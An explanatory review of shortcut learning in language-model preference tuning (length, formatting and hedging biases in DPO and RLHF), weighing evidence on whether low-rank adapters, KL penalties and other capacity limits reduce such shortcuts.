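# Limiting trainable capacity as a guard against shortcut learning during preference tuning

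## Preference tuning and the ways to limit what it can change

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to imitate good answers to instructions. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people or another model pick the better one, and train the model to write answers more like the preferred ones. The labels are meant to reflect an intended feature, such as correctness or relevance, but they also correlate with length, formatting, hedging and other surface cues that don't make an answer better. A model can learn a rule that relies on such a cue, called a shortcut, which fails when the cue no longer correlates with quality.

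One possible guard against shortcut learning is to limit the model's trainable capacity, meaning how much preference tuning can change it. Developers already do this for other reasons, mostly to save memory or keep training stable. There are reasonable arguments both for and against the idea that these limits also reduce shortcut learning.

Answer length is the plainest example of a shortcut. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, trained models on MultiPref, a public collection of judgments by 227 annotators. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). After ordinary preference tuning, average answer length rose from 288.6 to 384.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with half a billion weights, and from 309.7 to 378.2 for one with eight billion. Some of the extra length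 may have improved the answers. But both tuned models predicted the annotators' choices better on new pairs that differed in length than on pairs that did not, by roughly 13 and 9 percentage points, so length itself was part of what they had learned.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a current family of open language models, also lists length bias among the things models often learn from preference data alongside the useful signal. Even a small bias in the data can make a model's answers much longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues tuned an older model on dialogue data in which the winning answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the losing ones 75.7. The tuned model's answers were about twice as long.

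### From pairs of answers to a training loss

A preference label carries one piece of information: which answer won. To learn from it, a training method needs some account of how quality turns into choices, and most methods use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and ≻ means "is preferred to". The function r gives each answer a hidden score, or reward, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 higher has a 95% chance. The difference in scores is the log-odds of being preferred, the same unit as the 0.99 above.

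In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-tuning methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that the Bradley–Terry model assumes choices depend only on score differences and preferences are transitive, and that real preferences violate both assumptions. For shortcuts, the more damaging assumption is that each choice is a noisy but unbiased measurement of quality, which follows from the usual reading of r as quality. If the annotators share a bias toward long answers, that bias ends up in r. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels alone cannot separate this bias from quality, because adding a constant to the reward of every long answer and subtracting it from every annotator's bias toward length leaves the probability of every judgment unchanged. More pairs of the same kind therefore cannot show how much of the preference for length is deserved. Determining that requires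 something from outside the labels, and a limit on capacity is one candidate.

The older way to use the labels starts with a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

where y⁺ is the winner, y⁻ is the loser and E is the average over the dataset. The loss falls as the winners' scores pull ahead of the losers'. Reinforcement learning then takes over. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, subject to a penalty:

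maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The model under training, π, is a probability distribution over answers, and the reference model, π_ref, is the model before preference tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over answers that the tuned model generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of this penalty on language models, either held β fixed, which gives a plain KL penalty, or adjusted it during training to reach a chosen divergence, which works as a KL budget. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data. The penalty keeps the language model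 near such answers and also keeps its answers varied.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The division by β deserves a moment. Take two versions of an answer that differ only in length, and suppose the reward model gives the longer one an extra 0.99. The annotators favoured it at odds of about 2.7 to 1. The exact solution multiplies the reference model's odds by e^(0.99/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 20,000 when β is 0.1, both of them values that Park and colleagues tried. Real training stops far short of the exact solution. Still, the arithmetic shows how a moderate lean in the labels can turn into a strong habit in the model.

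Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and the loss contains nothing except the two language models:

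L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)))]

The quantity β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. Because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that longer answers can accumulate larger sums because they have more terms. DPO inherits β from the reinforcement learning objective, but the KL penalty is weaker than it looks because, as Raheja and Pochhi explain, the constraint holds only at the optimum and nothing enforces it during training.

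### Ways of holding the model back

The crudest limit is freezing, in which the developer keeps some layers at their reference values and trains the others. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) included two such restrictions among its baselines, on tasks other than preference tuning. One trained only the last two layers, and the other trained only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output.

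At the extreme, every layer except the last is frozen. In a reward model, the last layer is a single row of weights used to compute a weighted sum of the features in the network's internal representation of an answer. If the representation has 4,096 entries, training adjusts about 4,096 weights. The reward model can then reward only what a weighted sum of the existing features can capture.

A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA after the paper by Hu and colleagues, takes a different route. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a trainable correction, so that the layer computes with

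W + (α/r)BA

Suppose W is a 4096 × 4096 matrix and the rank r is 8. Then A is 8 × 4096 and B is 4096 × 8. A compresses an input of 4096 numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 into a correction to all 4096 outputs. However long training runs, the correction can respond to only eight independent directions in the input and change the output along only eight. The constant α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the reference when training begins.

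An adapter of rank r has r(n_in + n_out) trainable weights, where n_in and n_out are the sizes of the layer's input and output, while the full matrix has n_in × n_out. For a layer with input and output sizes of 4,096, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also uses to illustrate the count, a rank-8 adapter has 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 trainable weights in place of 16,777,216, or one for every 256. Raising the rank loosens the restriction. If every matrix has an adapter with a rank as high as its own, the method can express roughly what full fine-tuning, the training of all the weights, can express.

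The KL penalty and a penalty on the size of the weight change both leave every weight trainable. The KL penalty penalizes changes in what the model writes, while the weight penalty penalizes changes to the weights themselves. The weight penalty adds λ‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the loss, where θ is the list of current weights, θ_ref is the list of reference weights, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The two penalties can differ greatly for the same update, because a small weight change in a sensitive place may alter every answer, while a large one elsewhere may alter almost none.

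Early stopping limits how long training runs. *Olmo 3* describes making a single pass through the preference data and adjusting the learning rate and dataset size to control total optimization, because scores on some benchmarks peaked and then fell as the data grew. In their later reinforcement learning stage, the same developers dropped the KL term to allow less restricted updates, and saw no over-optimization as a result.

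### Three meanings of capacity

People use "capacity" for at least three quantities, and limiting one does not necessarily limit the others. The first is the size of the base model, which affects what the network can represent and which features it has before preference tuning. The second is the number of trainable weights, or the rank of the update, which determines how many different changes training can make. The third is how far the model may move from the reference model, in its outputs or its weights.

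The low-rank form of an adapter doesn't limit how far tuning can move the model. Even with a rank-one adapter, the smallest possible, multiplying the B matrix by ten makes the correction ten times as large without changing the rank or the number of weights. This scale also matters in practice. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) used rank-8 adapters in the reinforcement learning stage of preference tuning and reported a win rate about six points lower with α set to 1 than with α set to 64. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) likewise found adapters far more sensitive to the learning rate than to their other settings. Conversely, full fine-tuning under a very high β trains billions of weights but barely changes the outputs.

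Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, preference-tuned models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights from the older Pythia family. With the same settings of β, the smallest model drifted much further from its reference than the larger ones did, so choosing a smaller base model does not guarantee less drift.

For these reasons, casual comparisons can mislead. In the MultiPref experiment, Ferrara and colleagues trained every weight of the small model but only adapters in the large one. Answers grew by 33% for the small model and 22% for the large one. The number of trainable weights could account for this gap, but so could the models' different sizes and families, or their different distances from their references after training (a KL divergence per token of 0.033 for the small model and 0.018 for the large one).

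### Why limits might help, and why they might not

The argument for limiting trainable capacity is that it reduces overfitting. MultiPref holds 30,847 usable judgments. Full fine-tuning of a model with half a billion weights adjusts about 16,000 weights for each judgment, which is ample capacity to memorize individual labels, including careless ones. A restricted update has fewer ways to fit noise and keeps more of what the model knew before. Sun and colleagues found that they could drop the KL penalty under LoRA without lowering the win rate, and suggested that LoRA may already be limiting the model's drift as the penalty would. They lacked the hardware to repeat the test with full fine-tuning, and they say their hypothesis needs that test.

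This argument does not cover biases that most annotators share, such as a preference for long answers. Errors from careless labeling vary and tend to cancel out, but a shared bias is a consistent signal. It is often more consistent than correctness, because what makes an answer correct differs from prompt to prompt. A limit that prevents memorization could therefore still let the model learn the bias.

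A length rule also needs very little capacity. At every step the model computes a score for the token that ends the answer, and lowering that score makes answers longer. If the network's internal states share some component, a rank-one change to the output matrix is enough to lower it. The rule also requires little KL divergence from the starting model. If a model ends its answer with the same small probability after every token, raising the average length from 288.6 tokens to 384.5 means cutting that probability by a quarter, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.00012 per token. The small MultiPref model had moved by 0.033 per token, nearly 300 times as much. Real models do not stop at random, and longer answers need more content, so the actual divergence is higher. Even so, a limit on KL divergence would have to be very tight to rule out a change like this one, and a limit that tight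 might also rule out most of the useful learning. Rank-16 adapters did not prevent answers from getting longer in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), where answers to one set of questions grew from 100 tokens to 230.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) proposed that limits can make shortcut learning worse. They found that answer length alone accounted for the implicit reward better in smaller models and under smaller KL budgets, and hypothesized that a model limited in either way relies more on simple features. This can be true even though a tighter budget usually means shorter answers, because length can account for a larger share of a smaller overall change.

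One hypothesis is that a restricted update learns the intended feature about as well as full fine-tuning does but picks up less of the surface cues. Another is that the restriction limits learning of the intended feature first, because correctness takes more capacity to learn than length, so the shortcut survives or makes up a larger share of what the model learns. Both may be true, for different cues or kinds of limit. Telling them apart requires measuring the shortcut in restricted and fully fine-tuned models that do equally well on the intended task. Otherwise, a restricted model whose answers lengthened half as much may simply have learned half as much of everything.

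## How length, formatting and hedging become shortcuts

Researchers have studied length far more than any other surface cue. The evidence on formatting is newer but fairly clear, while the evidence on hedging is thin and points in the opposite direction. Most of the experiments compare how strongly the preference labels favor a cue with how strongly the trained model favors it, and the model's bias is usually stronger.

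### Length

Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of preference tuning came from length alone. They used three datasets: WebGPT (19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions), Stack (100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes), and RLCD (40,000 pairs of dialogue replies with machine-made labels). On each, they trained a reward model, then tuned a Llama model from 2023 against it with reinforcement learning. Answers got longer on all three datasets, from 203 to 257 tokens on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, with the largest increase on WebGPT.

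The labels favored longer answers only mildly. Always picking the longer answer agrees with 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, 59.6% of the Stack labels and 63.1% of the RLCD labels. But the reward models' scores for different answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The correlation was strongest for WebGPT, whose labels favored length least. The WebGPT reward model also predicted only 61.5% of unseen labels correctly, against 70% and 80% for the other two, so it may have relied on length because it had learned little else.

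To separate the effect of length from other changes, "A Long Way to Go" sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after tuning. If tuning had improved answers in other ways, the reward would have risen among answers of the same length. Such rises made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers started close to the length cap and had little room to grow.

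They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the language model only for getting close to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators (other language models) preferred the resulting answers to the untuned model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary preference tuning. The length-only and ordinary figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. The simulated annotators' own bias toward longer answers could explain part of this. To check, they sampled eight answers from the untuned model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens, longer than the 118 from length-only training, but won only 48% of the time. Training toward a length target therefore improved something besides length, and they suspect that the KL penalty helped by ruling out repetitive padding.

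Balancing the data, by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, had mixed effects. On Stack it removed the correlation between reward and length, and the tuned model's answers shrank to 148 tokens while winning 57% of comparisons with the ordinary tuned model. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. Tracking individual pairs during training showed that the reward models stayed unsure about most of them. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs they ranked confidently and correctly, and had lost in most of the pairs they confidently got wrong.

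Newer reward models still have the problem, though perhaps in a milder form. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and three commercial models acting as judges. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one cue, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. Models chose the wordier version about 60% of the time. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) also describes reward models as often mistaking verbosity for quality.

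### Formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted formatting patterns in winning and losing answers. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares answers from different models, 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers contained bold text. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers. The gap for bold text was much larger when GPT-4 was the judge. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, 42.8% of the answers GPT-4 chose contained bold text, compared with 16.8% of those it rejected.

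These counts don't establish a bias, because better models may also use more formatting. A controlled test therefore used 200 pairs for each pattern, in which the two answers were identical except for the pattern. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the bold version 89.5% of the time, and four of the six open preference models did so at least 95% of the time. But one DPO-tuned model, scored by its implicit reward, favoured bold text in only 37.5% of pairs, and one reward model favoured emojis in only 15%.

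A small amount of data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing a formatting pattern, such as lists or bold text, from a preference dataset. They then added a few pairs in which the winner had the pattern and the loser was the same answer without it. With no added pairs, the reward model favoured lists 51% of the time, close to even. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the dataset raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.70% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, the same additions raised the rate from 57.5% to 61% and then 88%. The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.70% was at most about 500 pairs.

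This setup makes the cue unusually easy to learn, because every pair with the pattern had it on the winning side and nothing else distinguished the two answers. Real data is messier, but the model learned the rule from a few hundred pairs, which suggests that it already represented lists and bold text and that training only had to attach a reward to them. A limit on trainable capacity would have to be severe to prevent that.

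The bias then affects whatever the reward model is used for. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With a reward model biased toward bold text and lists, raising n from 1 to 256 increased the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the language model, so freezing that model's weights or adding adapters to it would not have helped.

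Training against the same reward model produced larger shifts. The experiments covered offline DPO, which uses answers from the starting model; iterative DPO, which collects new answers from the current model over three rounds; and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. All runs started from an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | Grade-school maths accuracy |
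|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Iterative DPO made bold text about 70 times as common while maths accuracy rose by less than four points. The offline and iterative runs made equal numbers of queries to the reward model, so the extra bias didn't come from more data. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to repeated feedback, since each round starts from a model that already writes more bold text and the reward model selects for still more. They also replaced the reference model after every round, which could explain the bias too, because drift can accumulate even when each round stays near its own reference. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

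Some formatting helps readers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models chose the list version of an answer 89.5% of the time, but human judges mostly agreed, and the two disagreed less about lists than about any other cue. A preference for lists is a shortcut only when the list doesn't make the answer better.

### Hedging and vagueness

The available evidence shows a bias against hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty and uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure" for the latter. Uncertain phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%), so the labels did not favor confident phrasing as such.

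Again, a small difference in the labels accompanied a large difference in the reward model's scores. The researchers tested an open reward model that its developers had trained on these datasets, giving it questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Among the GPT-3 models they examined, the base and instruction-tuned versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the preference-tuned version expressed certainty more often than it hedged.

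Some penalty for hedging may be fair. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and confident ones 53%. An annotator who rates hedged answers lower will therefore often be rating wrong answers lower. But a model can respond by dropping the hedge and keeping the error. The openings in the capital-city test contained no answer, which shows that the reward model was penalizing the hedging phrase itself.

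*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a related bias. Reward models gave higher scores to answers with a high numerical confidence rating attached, and so did the implicit reward of a DPO-tuned model.

Reward models seem to favor vagueness, unlike hedging. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared answers that made a few specific claims with answers that made many general ones, and reward models chose the vague version much more often than people did. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs. The two results are compatible because a vague answer can still sound confident, as in "Exercise supports health", which contains no hedge and is hard to prove wrong.

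None of this is strong evidence about current models. The direct test of hedging used one small, older reward model and one type of question. Its labels were imbalanced by about half a percentage point. The vagueness test is more recent but used only 100 questions, mostly about language-processing research.

### From a lean in the labels to a learned weight

The five cues that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness) had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how preference tuning comes to rely on such cues, using a simplified version of DPO in which every step can be worked out.

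Describe each answer by a list of numbers φ(x, y), some measuring intended features and the others surface features. The model is log-linear, meaning that the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(weights · φ), and training adjusts only the weights. Let θ be the change in the weights from the reference model, so that θ = 0 when tuning begins. Let Δ = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) be the difference in features between the winner and the loser. The DPO loss then becomes

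L = −E[log σ(β θ·Δ)]

which is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Its gradient is −β E[wΔ], where w = 1 − σ(β θ·Δ) gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

At the start, θ = 0 and every pair has w = 1/2. The gradient is −(β/2)μ, where μ = E[Δ] is the average difference between winners and losers. Training moves against the gradient, so the first step changes each weight in θ in proportion to its entry in μ. If winners are longer on average, the weight on length goes up on that step, whatever the reason for the extra length.

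To find where training ends up, Moya and colleagues assume that the implicit rewards of winner and loser stay close together. In that case w ≈ 1/2 − (β/4)θ·Δ, and the gradient becomes

−(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ

where Σ = E[ΔΔᵀ] is a matrix that records how large each feature difference tends to be and how the differences vary together. Setting the gradient to zero gives the equilibrium:

θ = (2/β) Σ⁻¹μ

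With a single intended feature q and a single surface feature s, the learned weight on the surface feature is

θ_s = (2/β) · (Σ_qq μ_s − Σ_qs μ_q) / (Σ_qq Σ_ss − Σ_qs²)

Reliance on a surface cue has two parts, called mean bias and correlation leakage. Mean bias comes from μ_s, the average amount by which winners have more of the cue than losers. Correlation leakage comes from Σ_qs, which is nonzero when the cue and the intended feature tend to differ together. Leakage can produce a surface weight even when winners and losers have the same average length. Suppose longer answers tend to be less accurate, but annotators choose them just as often as shorter ones. Length must then make up for the lost accuracy, so the model learns a positive weight on it.

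Moya and colleagues prove that the surface weight is "generically" nonzero whenever either μ_s or Σ_qs is nonzero. The exception is when the two parts cancel. This happens for small differences if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on the intended feature, with a true weight of t. Then μ_q ≈ Σ_qq t/2 and μ_s ≈ Σ_qs t/2, and substituting these into the formula gives θ_s = 0. A learner with full access to the intended feature can therefore learn to give length no weight, even though the two are correlated. Lasting reliance on length requires another cause, such as annotators who reward length itself, or an intended feature that the model represents only in part, so that length stands in for the rest.

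Even when the surface weight ends at zero, the first training step raises it if winners are longer on average, and later training brings it back down. Stopping early could therefore leave a reliance on length that more training would have removed. Changing β does not alter the balance between the intended and surface weights. Doubling it, for example, halves every entry of θ.

Several assumptions limit how well this applies to real models. The features are assumed to be fixed and to divide cleanly into intended and surface ones, whereas a language model's features change during full fine-tuning. The approximation requires β θ·Δ to be much smaller than 1, and a value of 1 corresponds to only 73% confidence in a ranking, so the approximation best describes early or weak training. Another assumption is that changing only the surface features of an answer would not change people's preferences.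 That works as a definition of what ought to matter, but it poorly describes annotators who like long answers.

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the reliance on the cue, because the equilibrium depends only on μ and Σ, which are averages over the whole source of preference pairs. A larger sample estimates them more precisely but doesn't change them. Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance after deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, and a shift error, which does not shrink. The shift error does harm only if the relation between cue and quality changes unfavourably. If longer answers are still better by as much as they were in training, relying on length does little harm.

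Their experiments also fit this account outside the linear setting. A small neural network tuned with DPO ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly when the cue favored the worse answer, and more training data did not help. In a test with a language model, the intended features were a hotel's price, distance and rating, and the cues were details such as lobby size and number of employees. Ordinary DPO correctly ranked 92% of pairs resembling the training data, 74% when the cues were uninformative and 64% when they were reversed. They chose the features and correlations themselves, so the result confirms that the mechanism can operate in a language model but is weak evidence of how strong it is in natural preference data. They also propose a remedy, tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue.

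### A case where cues did not win

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) found that a model does not always take an available shortcut. The team trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights, on nine datasets with built-in false patterns. In one, correct answers about a document always contained a date. In another, every correct answer to a maths problem lay between 1 and 5. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples. The team used three methods: DPO, KTO (which learns from answers marked good or bad) and supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the correct answers and is not preference tuning. These combinations produced 162 trained models.

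Raising contamination from 10% to 90% never changed DPO's average accuracy on a dataset by more than about three percentage points. On maths problems whose correct solutions contained particular words, its accuracy rose slightly, from 77.5% to 78.1%. Supervised fine-tuning was less stable. When the correct response in most training examples was "no answer", its accuracy on document questions fell from 46.5% to 10.8%, while DPO's fell from 30.9% to 28.4%. But on the maths problems, supervised fine-tuning's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 64.3%.

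This doesn't prove that DPO resists shortcuts, for two reasons. First, the DPO runs made one pass through the data at a low learning rate, whereas the supervised runs made three passes at a rate nearly seven times as high. DPO's accuracy on document questions was close to 30% under almost every condition, as one would expect if training had barely changed the models. Second, the experiment measured accuracy on the task, not whether the models used the cue. A model that adds an unnecessary date to every correct answer has learned the false pattern, but its accuracy score doesn't fall. The results do show that heavy contamination doesn't always reduce accuracy, and that the damage depends on the task, the pattern and the training method.

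### Measuring reliance on a cue

The most direct measure divides test pairs by whether the cue agrees with quality:

gap = accuracy when the cue agrees − accuracy when the cue disagrees

The gap should be near zero for a model that ignores length, if the two groups are equally difficult, and is 100 percentage points for a model that always picks the longer answer. Moya and colleagues measured a gap of about 70 points for their small network. Accuracy on pairs where the cue disagrees is also informative by itself, and is usually the worst-group accuracy. Calculating either figure requires quality labels that don't share the bias, which are easy to get for invented hotels but expensive for open-ended writing.

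Pairs that differ only in the cue avoid some of this difficulty, since no one has to judge which content is better. Zhang and colleagues considered a model unbiased if it preferred the formatted version 50% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead used the rate at which people preferred that version as the standard. The human rate is a better standard for features that can be useful, such as lists, but using it would mean overlooking any bias that the human judges share.

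A length-controlled win rate measures the quality of a tuned model's answers rather than the quality of its rankings. A judge compares the answers with another model's, and a regression then estimates how often the tuned model would win if both answers were equally long. The regression adjusts only for length. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.2% to 33.1%. Over the same run, the share of answers containing bold text rose from almost zero to more than a quarter. GPT-4, the judge for this benchmark, strongly favors bold text, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning to use bold text as another shortcut.

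For a DPO-tuned model, one can also calculate the implicit reward of many answers and fit a straight line that predicts it from their length. The slope gives the extra reward per token, and R² gives the share of the variation in reward that length accounts for. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used such regressions to compare model sizes and KL budgets. A high R² doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut, because longer answers may be better in some datasets. Even when R² is high, the slope can be so small that length hardly affects what the model writes.

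### Why comparisons need matching

A restriction can improve one of these measures without improving the others. If a limit simply halves everything the model has learned, its answers will lengthen less, but the model will rank every pair as before, so neither the accuracy gap nor R² will change.

The accuracy gap can also mislead. Suppose full fine-tuning gets 85% of pairs right when length agrees with quality and 65% when it disagrees, while a low-rank adapter gets 70% and 60%. The adapter halves the gap from 20 points to 10, but it also lowers average accuracy from 75% to 65%. An early checkpoint from the full fine-tuning run might also have scored 70% and 60%, in which case training for less time would have worked just as well as using the adapter. A matched comparison would compare the adapter with that checkpoint, because the two do equally well on the intended task.

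Singhal and colleagues found that tripling the strength of the KL penalty on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, close to the original 100. The total gain in reward also fell, from 0.82 to 0.20. The part of the gain unrelated to length was 0.02 under the weaker penalty and 0.03 under the stronger one, so the model learned almost nothing besides length in either case. With the stronger penalty, the share of the gain unrelated to length rose from 2% to 15% on WebGPT and from 53% to 57% on Stack, but fell from 27% to 19% on RLCD.

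Methods must be matched on a test set where the cue doesn't predict which answer is better. If longer answers are usually better in the test set, a model that relies on length will score well, and matching on that score will count the shortcut as success. It is safer to match on pairs of answers of similar length, or on tasks with answers that a program can check. Each method also needs its own well-chosen learning rate, because an adapter trained at a rate that suits full fine-tuning may learn too little to reach the same accuracy at any checkpoint.

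## Why restricting a model can remove some shortcuts and favour others

Limiting trainable capacity makes complicated rules harder to learn than simple ones, whether or not they are shortcuts. A limit can therefore remove a shortcut that is more complicated than the rule the labels should teach, but if the shortcut is simpler, the model can end up learning little else. The evidence comes mostly from image classifiers, linear models and small networks, so applying it to preference tuning requires some inference.

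### The cost of a rule in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as data compression. Suppose someone has to send the labels of N examples to a person who already has the inputs. They could send a rule that predicts the labels, then correct its errors. A more complicated rule takes more bits to send, while a more accurate one needs fewer corrections. The best rule has the lowest total:

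total cost = bits for the rule + N × excess bits per example

The excess is the average number of bits per label beyond what the true label probabilities would require (a KL divergence). The number of bits needed to describe the rule is fixed, but the excess adds up with every example. So a simple, crude rule gives the shortest total description when data is scarce, but with enough data the most accurate rule does, however complicated it is.

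The formula also fits preference tuning, at least formally, because the Bradley–Terry loss on a pair is the code length needed to send its preference label, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each).

When a shortcut is simpler than the intended rule but less accurate, such as recognizing waterbirds by the water behind them, the learner starts with the shortcut and switches to the intended rule once it has enough data. It needs less data to switch if the shortcut often fails in the training set, or if the intended rule is only slightly more complicated.

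A shortcut can also be more complicated than the intended rule and more accurate on the training data. Training data often comes from several sources, which Marty and colleagues call environments, and a cue may mean different things in each. A model that can identify the source from incidental details can interpret the cue correctly in every source it has seen, then fail on a new one. More data does harm in this case because the accuracy gained by learning those details eventually outweighs the added complexity.

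If both shortcuts are available, the learner uses the simple shortcut on small datasets, the intended rule on intermediate ones, and the complicated shortcut on large ones.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

To test this, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. Each digit was red or green, and the relation between colour and label reversed between two environments. In some versions, the last column of pixels also held a watermark chosen from a set of patterns specific to the environment.

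In one version, colour was a simple shortcut. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always predicted it. Relying on colour therefore left an excess of 0.81 bits per image compared with relying on shape. The networks used colour when the training set was small and shape when it was larger.

The other version had a complicated shortcut. The environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. Shape could predict at most 85% of the labels because the researchers had flipped the other 15%. But a network that memorized all 100 watermark patterns could identify the environment and then read the label from the colour without error. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and fell as the networks switched to the watermarks.

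Marty and colleagues also predicted when these switches would happen. They trained separate networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and estimated each rule's complexity from the extra prediction error that built up before the network learned it. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. A noisier colour cue made networks switch to shape earlier, and a larger set of watermarks delayed the switch away from shape.

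This test measures how quickly a network learns a rule, based on how few examples it needs. The experiment supports the claim that when several features compete, a network first uses the one it learns fastest alone. This result is useful, but narrower than a claim about complexity in general. The networks also started from random weights, and the features were easy to separate. Pretraining should make any rule that uses features the model already has quicker to learn, as Marty and colleagues point out, so the order in which rules are easiest to learn could be different in a language model.

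### What a cap would do

An invented example makes the window concrete. Suppose three rules are available, with these costs in bits:

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Excess bits per example | Total at 5,000 examples | Total at 50,000 | Total at 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.10 | 600 | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Intended rule | 1,100 | 0.02 | 1,200 | 2,100 | 11,100 |
| Environment-specific rule | 5,100 | 0 | 5,100 | 5,100 | 5,100 |

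The intended rule takes 1,000 more bits than the shortcut but saves 0.08 bits per example, so the learner switches to it at 1,000/0.08 = 12,500 examples. The environment-specific rule takes another 4,000 bits and saves a further 0.02 bits per example, so the learner switches again at 4,000/0.02 = 200,000 examples.

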